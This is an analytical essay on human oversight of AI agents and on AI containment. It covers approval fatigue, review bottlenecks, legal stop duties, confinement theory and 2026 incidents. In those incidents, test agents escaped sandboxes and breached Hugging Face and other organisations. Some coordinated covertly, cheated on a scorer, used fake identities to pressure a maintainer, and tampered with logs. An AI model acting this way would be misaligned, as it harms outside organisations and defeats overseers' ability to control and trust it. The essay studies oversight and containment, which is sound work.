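| Has time | A few seconds are enough | Careful reading would take days, and customers are waiting |
| Has authority | The technician runs the server | The technician may refuse, but the finance director wants the change today |
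| Is willing to refuse | Refusing costs nothing | The technician has no specific objection, and the last fifty changes worked |

A company can give its reviewers more time and authority, but it can't hire someone who understands its payment code better than the model does if no such person exists. A reviewer who can't tell harmful changes from useful ones will block both at the same rate. If the reviewer refuses 3 per cent of changes at random, about 97 per cent of the harmful ones will still go through.

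Reviewers don't always have to know as much as the system, because checking an answer can be easier than finding it. A technician reviewing new payment code, for example, could run it on last year's payments and compare the totals. Like an oracle's certified proofs, this test covers only what somebody thought to check. It could miss a fault in refunds made in a currency the company began accepting this year.

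People don't always stop an obvious danger, even when they have the authority to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI systems, describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone could have used, and he died ten days later. Someone reviewing software usually sees no emergency and has to refuse because of harm that might happen later.

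### How users of Claude Code oversee it

The best data on how people use their power to approve an AI agent's actions come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers late 2025 and early 2026. At that time, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked users to approve each action by default. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40 per cent.

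Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn runs from when Claude starts work to when it stops. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions one by one to supervising and stepping in when necessary.

The reasons for interrupting make this less reassuring. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent), and the second was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons listed. The interruptions show that experienced users monitor whether the work is going well, but they don't show how often those users would notice a harmful command.

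Claude also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Such questions are useful when the model is unsure what its user wants, but they can't restrict a model whose goals nobody has checked, because the model decides when to ask.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th-percentile length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, whereas Anthropic would have expected sudden jumps if better models were the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, which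 it calls a "deployment overhang".

As further support, it cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a person would need, measured on tasks where nobody intervenes and mistakes have no real consequences. Turn length is the time Claude runs before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. If Claude takes twenty minutes to do a task that would take a person five hours, METR counts five hours and Anthropic counts twenty minutes. METR's estimate therefore doesn't mean that the model could run for five hours and was allowed only 45 minutes.

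The claim of an overhang is plausible as far as ability goes, but whether a model can "handle" more autonomy also depends on how much failure its users will accept. Few companies would let a system that succeeds half the time change their payment code unsupervised.

Oversight was also weaker on harder work. Among customers who connected Claude to their own software, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures rely on Claude's own classifications, which sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the true figures may be lower. On the most complex tasks, a reviewer is also least likely to understand an action's effects.

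### Automation bias and repeated prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without looking for evidence against it. Habit can make this worse when people respond to approval prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of permission prompts, and warned of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

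By August 2026, users accepted 97 per cent of Claude's commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands may have deserved acceptance, so the high rate doesn't prove that users were careless. However, the same users rejected 39 per cent of Claude's plans. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes the whole job in ordinary language and comes up less often than a command. People may also reject plans more freely because changing a plan is a normal part of working together.

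In a controlled experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude, and at one point replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. Fatigue can explain the fall, but most testers approved the command even at the start.

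Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those it considers dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands it missed, or 5 per cent, well below their average of 13.6 per cent, so the two probably tended to recognise the same obvious dangers. Requiring both to accept a command would have raised the share blocked to 89.6 per cent.

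The testers had less to lose than most users, because they weren't working on their own projects and nothing dangerous could run. Anthropic also sells the product, so it has an interest in showing that the product needs less supervision. In its earlier evaluation, which used 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, the automatic check missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said then that the check could not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and it still advises people to review those changes themselves. The experiment shows that routine approval can be a very weak limit, but it didn't measure how well a trained reviewer would do with one important decision a day.

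### More work than people can review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI in June 2025. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges them. The share of new pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost zero at the start of 2024 to about 90 per cent by April 2026.

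Pull requests had risen to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and reviewers to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to review. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from about 39 per cent. A typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share that no person reviewed nearly tripled, and because the total had also tripled, the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold.

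This didn't cause an obvious collapse in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes didn't need an unusual number of follow-up repairs. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. Human reviews may have been preventing few of the faults these measures detect, or the automated reviewers, whose coverage rose from about 19 to 84 per cent of pull requests, may have caught what people no longer did.

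Public code shows a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-hosting site GitHub. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI authorship, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so people who submitted many changes may account for it. Among people who later ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30 per cent. This group therefore had less of its work reviewed than others did even before it used agents.

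A simple formula shows how many reviewers universal approval would need. If $n$ agents each take $a$ consequential actions an hour and each review takes $t$ minutes, the number of reviewers who must be working at any moment is

$$R = \frac{n \, a \, t}{60}$$

If 30,000 agents each take one consequential action an hour and each review takes two minutes, $R$ is 1,000. Keeping 1,000 people at work day and night takes about 4,200 employees on 40-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. The company would need still more because actions don't arrive evenly, and a team with no spare capacity falls behind whenever they arrive faster than average.

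Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time on its main internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The company's monitor analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month. If all of them came from that platform, each agent made about 45 decisions an hour. If a person took two minutes to approve each decision, about 45,000 people would have been needed at any moment.

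CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that an automatic system screened every action by the agents before it was carried out and blocked about one in 47,000. That is roughly 29 an hour, few enough for one person to check at two minutes each. A separate system flagged about 100,000 records of the agents' work a week for further automatic review, and people saw about 50 of them. At these volumes, human judgement can limit the agents only if the automatic systems choose the right cases for people to review.

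### Reducing the load

One proposal is to require approval only for actions that nobody can undo. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe how their employer, ExxonMobil, could decide what an agent may do separately from what it is able to do. At the middle of five levels, an agent may act without explicit approval only if people can reverse the action or have prepared a way to limit the damage. Changes to stored code count as reversible, because the storage system keeps the old version, but commands to an industrial chemical process do not.

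This could greatly reduce the load. In a study of agents, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 per cent of actions by its customers' agents were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that share applied to the company's own 30,000 agents, reviewing only the irreversible decisions would take about 360 people at any moment instead of 45,000. But somebody has to decide which actions are irreversible. Claude did this in that study, and a system that knows more than its reviewers may be the only one able to foresee that a change can't be undone. A reversible action can also do lasting harm if nobody notices it in time. The company can restore the old payment code in seconds, but it may not recover money that the new code has already sent to the wrong accounts.

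AI can also help the reviewer or make most of the decisions, as auto mode does. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand changes or guide their review. Its results don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling more changes. However, interviews suggested that teams may have adopted AI review because they already had too much to read, so the results can't show how they would have managed without it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, which uses AI heavily in its own programming, said in June that human code review had become its new bottleneck.

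AI assistance doesn't reliably make a review shorter either. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review than human-written code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of rounds stayed the same, but AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to merge after the first human review.

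An automatic reviewer can read much faster than a person and doesn't get tired. But it can make mistakes, and Ball and colleagues proved that there can be no general guarantee that an outside filter will recognise every model's harmful answers. People can compare the reviewer's decisions with their own on easy cases, but when no person understands a case, they have to infer its reliability from its record on other cases.

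A company can also limit how fast its agents act. If 100 reviewers each take two minutes per action, they can check 3,000 actions an hour, enough for 30,000 agents to each take one consequential action every ten hours. Limiting an agent to, say, five payments an hour also limits the damage it can do before somebody notices. But the company gives up some of the speed that makes agents commercially attractive, and having more time doesn't ensure that reviewers understand the actions they check.

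### Legal duties of oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, lending and policing. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

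Article 14 of the EU AI Act generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve every action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article does more to ensure that reviewers understand the system and have the authority to intervene than to ensure that they have enough time. Telling reviewers about automation bias may also do little to help someone facing their fiftieth approval request.

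These duties do not yet apply. According to The National Law Review, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

Anthropic argues against a legal requirement for people to approve every action, which it says would create friction "without necessarily producing safety benefits". It says regulators should instead ask whether people can monitor and intervene effectively. The company would profit from a lighter rule, but its testers' poor record with dangerous commands supports its argument about routine prompts. The argument is weaker outside programming. Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to test before release, whereas in medicine or law checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. The power to interrupt is less useful when a harmful answer is hard to notice.

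Binding legal requirements about stopping AI are also rare. Perez surveyed 40 laws and other instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found such requirements in only seven. None fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may start again. The United States has no federal regime for stopping AI, though a member of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026.

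Perez also had two language models from different companies classify reports of harm from AI, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually legal authority for economic and informational harms, and the technical means for agents. Different companies may control parts of an agent, such as the model, the computers it runs on and the accounts it uses, so stopping one part may leave the activity running elsewhere. Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at each of these places, and emergency powers for authorities to order a halt.

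### The proposal to bar fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should keep some control over every system. They describe a scale that runs from a model whose output affects nothing else in a program to one that writes and runs new code. After reviewing the possible benefits and harms at each level, they conclude that the risks to people grow as users hand over control, and that full autonomy has no clear benefit to offset them. They prefer agents that choose among functions people have written.

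One argument for human control draws on a false alarm in 1980, when American warning computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The example supports human control where people have an independent source of evidence, but a technician who knows about a proposed change only from the model's description has nothing to check that description against.

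Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge the opposing view that artificial general intelligence would have to be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. They answer that people should still keep some control of it. This is a judgement about which risks are worth taking, and their review of benefits and harms doesn't measure how much help people would give up by doing so.

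It is also unclear which systems the proposal would bar. Its scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top, which would include a programming agent in a sealed container whose user approves every command. Such agents were already in everyday use by 2026. Its written definition is narrower, covering only systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition would allow even an unsupervised agent, as long as it can't get past the constraints people have set.

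## Whether isolation holds against a more capable system

People have less need to approve each of an agent's actions if it can't get past the constraints they have set. Isolation, which separates a system from outside networks and equipment, is meant to be such a constraint. Writers on AI have argued since the 1990s that isolation will fail once a system is much more capable than its guards. The first real evidence on this came in 2026, when AI agents under test at several organisations acted against real companies and people outside.

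### How the argument developed

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that confining superhuman machines is "intrinsically impractical". He was replying to Drexler, who held that people could confine such machines and safely examine and use their results. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in their own home, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly (quoted in the forum post *satchlj's Shortform*). He had little doubt that, within years of their own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that also led to their release.

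At that ratio, five years for the prisoner is less than three minutes for the masters. The prisoner has plenty of time to plan, but the masters can barely answer one message in three minutes, so any plan that needs their cooperation can proceed only as fast as they respond.

According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report of a talk by the philosopher David Chalmers, he thought the most plausible route to superhuman AI was simulated evolution inside a virtual world that people create and monitor. He also thought this was the safest route, provided that nothing inside learned about the world outside. But a year later, in *The Singularity*, he judged that a superintelligence that wanted to escape from a virtual world almost certainly would.

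Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who defined the Oracle AI in 2012, took a middle position. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a companion to their paper, warns that people could fall into an oracle's traps or come to depend on it, but considers oracles "strictly safer than general AIs". In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) tried to turn Chalmers' idea into a confinement protocol, and claimed only that it might delay harm while people benefited from the system. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) pointed out that the danger could begin before anyone used the system, because a system as intelligent as a person might have incentives to tamper with its own tests.

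The pessimistic argument needs four premises:

1. A boundary that lets useful work through has some opening.
2. A more capable system finds the opening before its guards do.
3. The system has a reason to use it.
4. One failure is enough.

Chalmers' later judgement is already conditional on the system wanting to escape. A system that knew of a way out but had no use for it would stay where it was.

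### The undecidability proof

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues tried to settle the question mathematically in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict that it would harm people, and allows it to act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a procedure, $\text{Harm}(R, D)$, that determines in finite time, for any program $R$ and input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ would harm people.

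Their proof that no such procedure exists relies on the halting problem. In the 1930s Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually finish or run forever. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Take any program $T$ and input $I$, where $T$ only calculates and can't affect the outside world.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs $T$ on $I$ and, if $T$ ever finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
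3. HaltHarm harms people if $T$ finishes, and harms nobody if $T$ runs forever. In symbols,

$$\text{Harm}(\text{HaltHarm}, (T, I)) = \text{true} \iff T \text{ halts on } I$$

4. A procedure that could always detect harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues is valid, but it concerns a procedure that judges every program correctly, and isolation doesn't require one. Guards who block every program they can't prove harmless will never let a harmful one through. They will also block some harmless programs, which doesn't meet the paper's definition of containment but may be acceptable.

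The proof also assumes that the machine has an instruction that harms people. Isolation is meant to keep anything the program does from harming people. If it succeeds, HaltHarm can't carry out its last step.

Real computers, unlike the machines in the proof, have limited memory. A computer with $n$ bits of memory can be in at most $2^n$ states. If it receives no new input and makes no random choices, it must either finish or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever, so its halting problem is solvable in principle. This is little help in practice, since even 300 bits allow about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A timer that cuts the power after an hour is more useful, because it stops every program without anyone having to predict whether the program would halt.

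A problem with no general solution can still be solvable in particular cases, as an example from Alfonseca and colleagues shows. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs of its size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, and when the paper was written, nobody had managed to prove that about 40 very small programs run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases of that size with a computer-checked proof.

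Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can prove things about restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but argue that a superintelligence useful against epidemics or poverty would have to run unrestricted programs and take in the state of the world. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone could verify the superintelligence. But the people containing it could try to verify the enclosure instead, which is a far simpler program. If they succeeded, the guarantee would cover only the escape routes they had specified, not the effect of the system's answers on the people who read them.

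The theorem therefore doesn't establish that every useful boundary has an exploitable opening. A simpler reason to expect one is that useful work has to leave by some route, and somebody has to make sure that nothing else can use that route. The events of 2026 show that this can be hard.

### Broken boundaries and open ones

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped their enclosures and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and the longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists what they reached. OpenAI's first disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during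 exercises run with an outside company, Irregular. In the last week of July, agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also targeted real people and organisations.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boundary | A separate enclosure for each test run, no open internet, and an internal service that supplied software packages | A simulated network without internet access | A cyber challenge, with no permission to act against outsiders |
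| Actual boundary | Many runs shared the internal service, which could reach the internet and had flaws nobody knew about | Live internet access that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about | The agents could act on the live internet |
| What the agents reached | 41 Hugging Face production servers, four private code repositories and, separately, control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Real systems at three organisations, including several hundred rows of one database | The maintainer of an open-source project, among others |
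| How it ended | Hugging Face cut off access, and OpenAI stopped the tests a week later | A review in July found attacks going back to April | The maintainer refused the agent's code, and AISI knew of no real-world harm |

The agents breached OpenAI's boundary with the internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws. The boundary between the agents was much weaker. OpenAI had meant agents on different tasks to work separately but gave many of them the same credentials for the internal service. In May they began leaving one another messages there, which they could do without exploiting a flaw.

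Anthropic and Irregular never properly isolated their exercise. Each thought it had no internet connection, and the prompt told the models so. The models were told to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise. Among 141,006 runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, Anthropic found six in which this happened. By September it had found a fourth incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents happened in evaluations by the same partner. *A New Claude’s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces them all to one misconfiguration.

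At AISI, agents broke a limit on their conduct, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards against cyber misuse switched off, took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept malicious code. DHInsights distinguishes this case from containment failures elsewhere because the agent chose to manipulate people, and adds that the agent altered the record when caught.

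DHInsights also reports that Meta disclosed in early August that one of its models had breached an outside company during a test. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) names Google among the companies that have reported agents going rogue. A model can reach an outside company through a broken boundary or one that somebody left open, so these two disclosures alone don't favor either explanation.

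The two failures have different remedies. A company can prevent the kind Anthropic had by testing every connection before the exercise starts, however capable the model is. The kind OpenAI had would get worse as models become more capable, because they would find flaws that less capable models miss.

### Whether the system finds the opening first

OpenAI's agents found flaws that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. They first got unintended internet access on 26 May. OpenAI took the damaged service offline on 5 July, blocked the routes it had identified, and resumed its cyber evaluations two days later. The agents regained internet access on 8 July through a route nobody had blocked.

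OpenAI staff saw warning signs weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to the evaluation, and they advised that there was no need to stop the run. Incident responders still didn't understand the message board's significance when they rebuilt the service in July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The agents were better than the staff at finding flaws, but the attack also required people to misjudge what they had already seen.

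The number of agents gave them another advantage. About 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 took part in the attack, according to FIE UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. Small chances add up across many agents, as they do across repeated attempts to persuade a guard. If each of 1,200 agents, working alone, had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, at least one would succeed about 70 per cent of the time. It could then tell the others. If the agents had been properly separated, each would have had to find its own way out, and none could have continued where another stopped.

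If an enclosure has 50 openings and its guards have a 98 per cent chance of finding each one, they will find all 50 only about 36 per cent of the time. With five openings, they will find them all about 90 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes that the openings are independent, which real ones aren't, but it helps explain why removing a service is often safer than repairing it. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment.

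The people guarding a confined AI can also use capable models to look for flaws. OpenAI has used its own models to search its important infrastructure for weaknesses. The confined system therefore isn't necessarily better at finding openings than its guards. However, if the guards can't check the goals of the model they use, they can't be sure it reports everything it finds.

Anthropic's incidents show that the people guarding a system can overlook even an obvious opening for months. Once through it, the models got into the outside companies with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. Because the path was open, the incidents provide no evidence about whether the guards or the models would find a hidden flaw first.

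### The reasons that agents had to leave

According to older arguments, a system would want freedom because freedom helps with almost any goal. In the 2026 incident, the goal was a score on ExploitGym, an OpenAI evaluation in which agents had to exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, 198 of its 898 tasks remained unsolved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

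Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. They had read a public version of the scoring rules that included a check on how an agent had found the answer, and they looked for a way around that check. OpenAI's internal version had no such check, so none of the work they did after developing the cheat, including the attack on Hugging Face, improved their scores.

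Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true of its aim, but it still compromised the systems it entered. Some agents noted in their private reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised, and continued. At least one refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the forum page for the investigators' report. Agents with the same task and opportunity could evidently behave differently.

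Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, wrote the report with two members of METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that they worked at OpenAI for six days in total and that, except where noted, the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions. A commenter on the forum page objected that such restrictive terms fell well short of real independence. The findings about motive are also only as reliable as the agents' written reasoning, which was the best available record of their motives.

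OpenAI thinks its own training contributed. During one training run that fed into the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same evaluation, and found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Developers therefore partly control whether a system has a reason to leave.

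Anthropic's models left isolation for a different reason. They believed they were still inside it. They reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on in all four of its runs. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package on the real internet would be wrong, then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and published the package, which ran on 15 real computers. The newest, an internal research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic warns against inferring a trend from so few cases. It also suggests that the models might never have gone online if the prompt had clearly stated which systems were in scope.

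### A test with deliberate gaps

In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, an evaluation that comes close to testing a model's motive to escape separately from its skill. The model does routine system administration inside an enclosure with a deliberate gap that is easy to find. Something useful for the task, such as a password or a file, lies outside. Some tasks are impossible without leaving, according to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026). The prompts may stress urgency, but none gives permission to leave. A second enclosure, cut off from the real world, surrounds the first.

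Across more than 1,700 scenarios, the four most recent Claude models looked outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. They misused what they found in only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent, where misuse means a use that no reasonable reading of the task would allow. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* gives corresponding figures of 12.7 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5, both older models. Mythos 5 also took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI.

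When Anthropic described the enclosure to the models and added six clear rules, they went outside it 68 to 96 per cent less often. The recent models then left in about 2 per cent of scenarios or fewer, while Mythos 5 still left in nearly a quarter. Giving models a tool to report the gap, which gave them an alternative to getting round an obstacle, also helped, by 7 to 33 percentage points.

The newest models misbehaved least in these scenarios, which counts against the idea that more capable systems will always be more inclined to leave. But the four recent models mentioned that they might be in a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, and the two older ones did so in 29 and 36 per cent. Anthropic can't fully explain the improvement, and doesn't know whether suspecting a test made the newer models more careful or whether the same training produced both the suspicion and the care. If their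 caution depends on suspecting a test, it could disappear in ordinary work, where they would suspect one less often.

Anthropic says its rates don't estimate how often models misbehave like this in real use, where gaps may be rarer and harder to find. The products also have safeguards that Anthropic switched off for the test.

### A room that earns nothing when it opens

Designers could build a model that gains nothing by leaving its isolation, rather than rely on its restraint. Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter proposed such a system, BoMAI, in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). BoMAI learns by reward, runs on a computer in a sealed room and talks with a human operator.

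*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) describes the arrangement in more detail. BoMAI works in episodes with a time limit, and it cares only about the reward in the current one. The room has a single door, and information can't leave while it is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode first. If an episode has $m$ steps and the operator presses the button at step $k$, the system's total reward is

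$$\sum_{t=1}^{k} r_t + \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} 0$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each worth up to one point. If BoMAI persuades the operator to open the door at step 60, it gives up as many as 40 points. It might foresee that its words would lead the operator to hand it every computer on Earth, but none of those computers could add a point to an episode that had already ended.

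BoMAI's designers expect a sufficiently advanced system to infer that an outside world exists, so their argument doesn't depend on keeping it ignorant. They prove, given a further assumption, that BoMAI will probably become "unambitious" in the long run, meaning that it stops seeking power in the outside world. For the period before then, they argue only informally that a system that sees its reward stop whenever the door opens should soon learn that leaving is pointless. They acknowledge that BoMAI isn't practical.

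The agents in OpenAI's evaluation had the opposite incentive, since they believed that what they found outside could raise their scores. OpenAI could have ended each run with a score of zero at the first forbidden connection. This would have removed the motive for agents that knew and cared about the rule, provided that the software caught every such connection. In Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's room, the door cannot open unnoticed, but an agent could leave undetected through a flaw that nobody has discovered and go on earning reward. Their answer to the premise about motive therefore assumes that the room has no other exit.

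Like the counterfactual oracle, BoMAI is safe only if it pursues the reward its designers chose. It also must not optimize for anything beyond the current episode. Training a predictor with no preferences about outcomes would avoid the need for such a reward, if it worked. BoMAI's answers can still affect the world after the operator leaves, so they need the same care as any other oracle's.

### Whether one failure is enough

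None of the failures reported in these accounts led to a catastrophe. Dubach reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July and that the company cut off their access on 13 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before it knew who was responsible. So an outside company with no control over the enclosure stopped the attack after OpenAI had failed to do so.

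OpenAI took longer. Its decisive alert, about the agents' activity on its own network, came on 19 July, six days after they had lost access to Hugging Face. The next day its staff connected the two cases. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and began rebuilding the compromised systems. By 25 July the company had stopped all training and use of the main model. Earlier repairs had been less thorough, and during the same week agents from a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

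Such attacks are too fast for people to realistically detect on their own. Dubach's total of 17,613 recorded actions over about five days averages more than two a minute, day and night. OpenAI says the automatic reviewer in its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. The company had left such safeguards off during the tests to measure what the models could do at full strength.

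In Anthropic's case, detection largely failed. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody at the company noticed until late July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach hadn't noticed either. In one incident, the public software registry removed the harmful package on its own initiative after about an hour. At AISI, the last defence was a volunteer or employee on an open-source project who read some code and rejected it.

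Whether a single failure is enough depends on how the chance of escape combines with the chance of containing it afterwards. If each run has a probability $p$ of a serious escape, and a probability $q$ that nobody contains the escape in time, then over $N$ independent runs the chance of at least one uncontained escape is

$$1 - (1 - pq)^N$$

With $p$ and $q$ both at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent over 1,000 runs and 39 per cent over 5,000. Halving $q$ has the same effect as halving $p$, so spending on detection can be worth as much as spending on stronger isolation.

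Some harms can't be undone even if monitoring detects them. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but no one can reverse a death or recall a published secret. A system that had copied itself to computers its developers couldn't find would also be hard to stop, though Anthropic reports that none of its models tried to copy itself out. The OpenAI agents were easy to notice because their messages and heavy traffic helped bring down a shared service. A system trying to stay unnoticed would presumably behave differently, and Greenblatt reports that some of the agents had already tried to tamper with logs.

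One of the three investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. That is a personal opinion, but the evidence doesn't rule it out. In 2026 one failure wasn't enough to cause disaster, and the systems that failed were pursuing test scores and left a great deal of evidence.

### Cutting every connection

The obvious response is to disconnect dangerous systems completely. Alfonseca and colleagues consider a superintelligence in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and object that people would lose its enormous benefits. That is certainly true if the system produces no output at all. In practice, though, disconnection usually means removing network access while people keep reading the system's answers. The system can still influence people through those answers, as Vinge described and as the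 AI-box players did.

On 20 July, OpenAI took an emergency measure close to disconnection by denying all outside network access to programs in the research environment where the agents had worked. It planned to restore access case by case, under restrictions. The company had originally allowed some access because models needed software packages and web pages for many tasks. Engineers could copy much of this material into an enclosure beforehand, but models would lack current information and any package nobody thought to copy.

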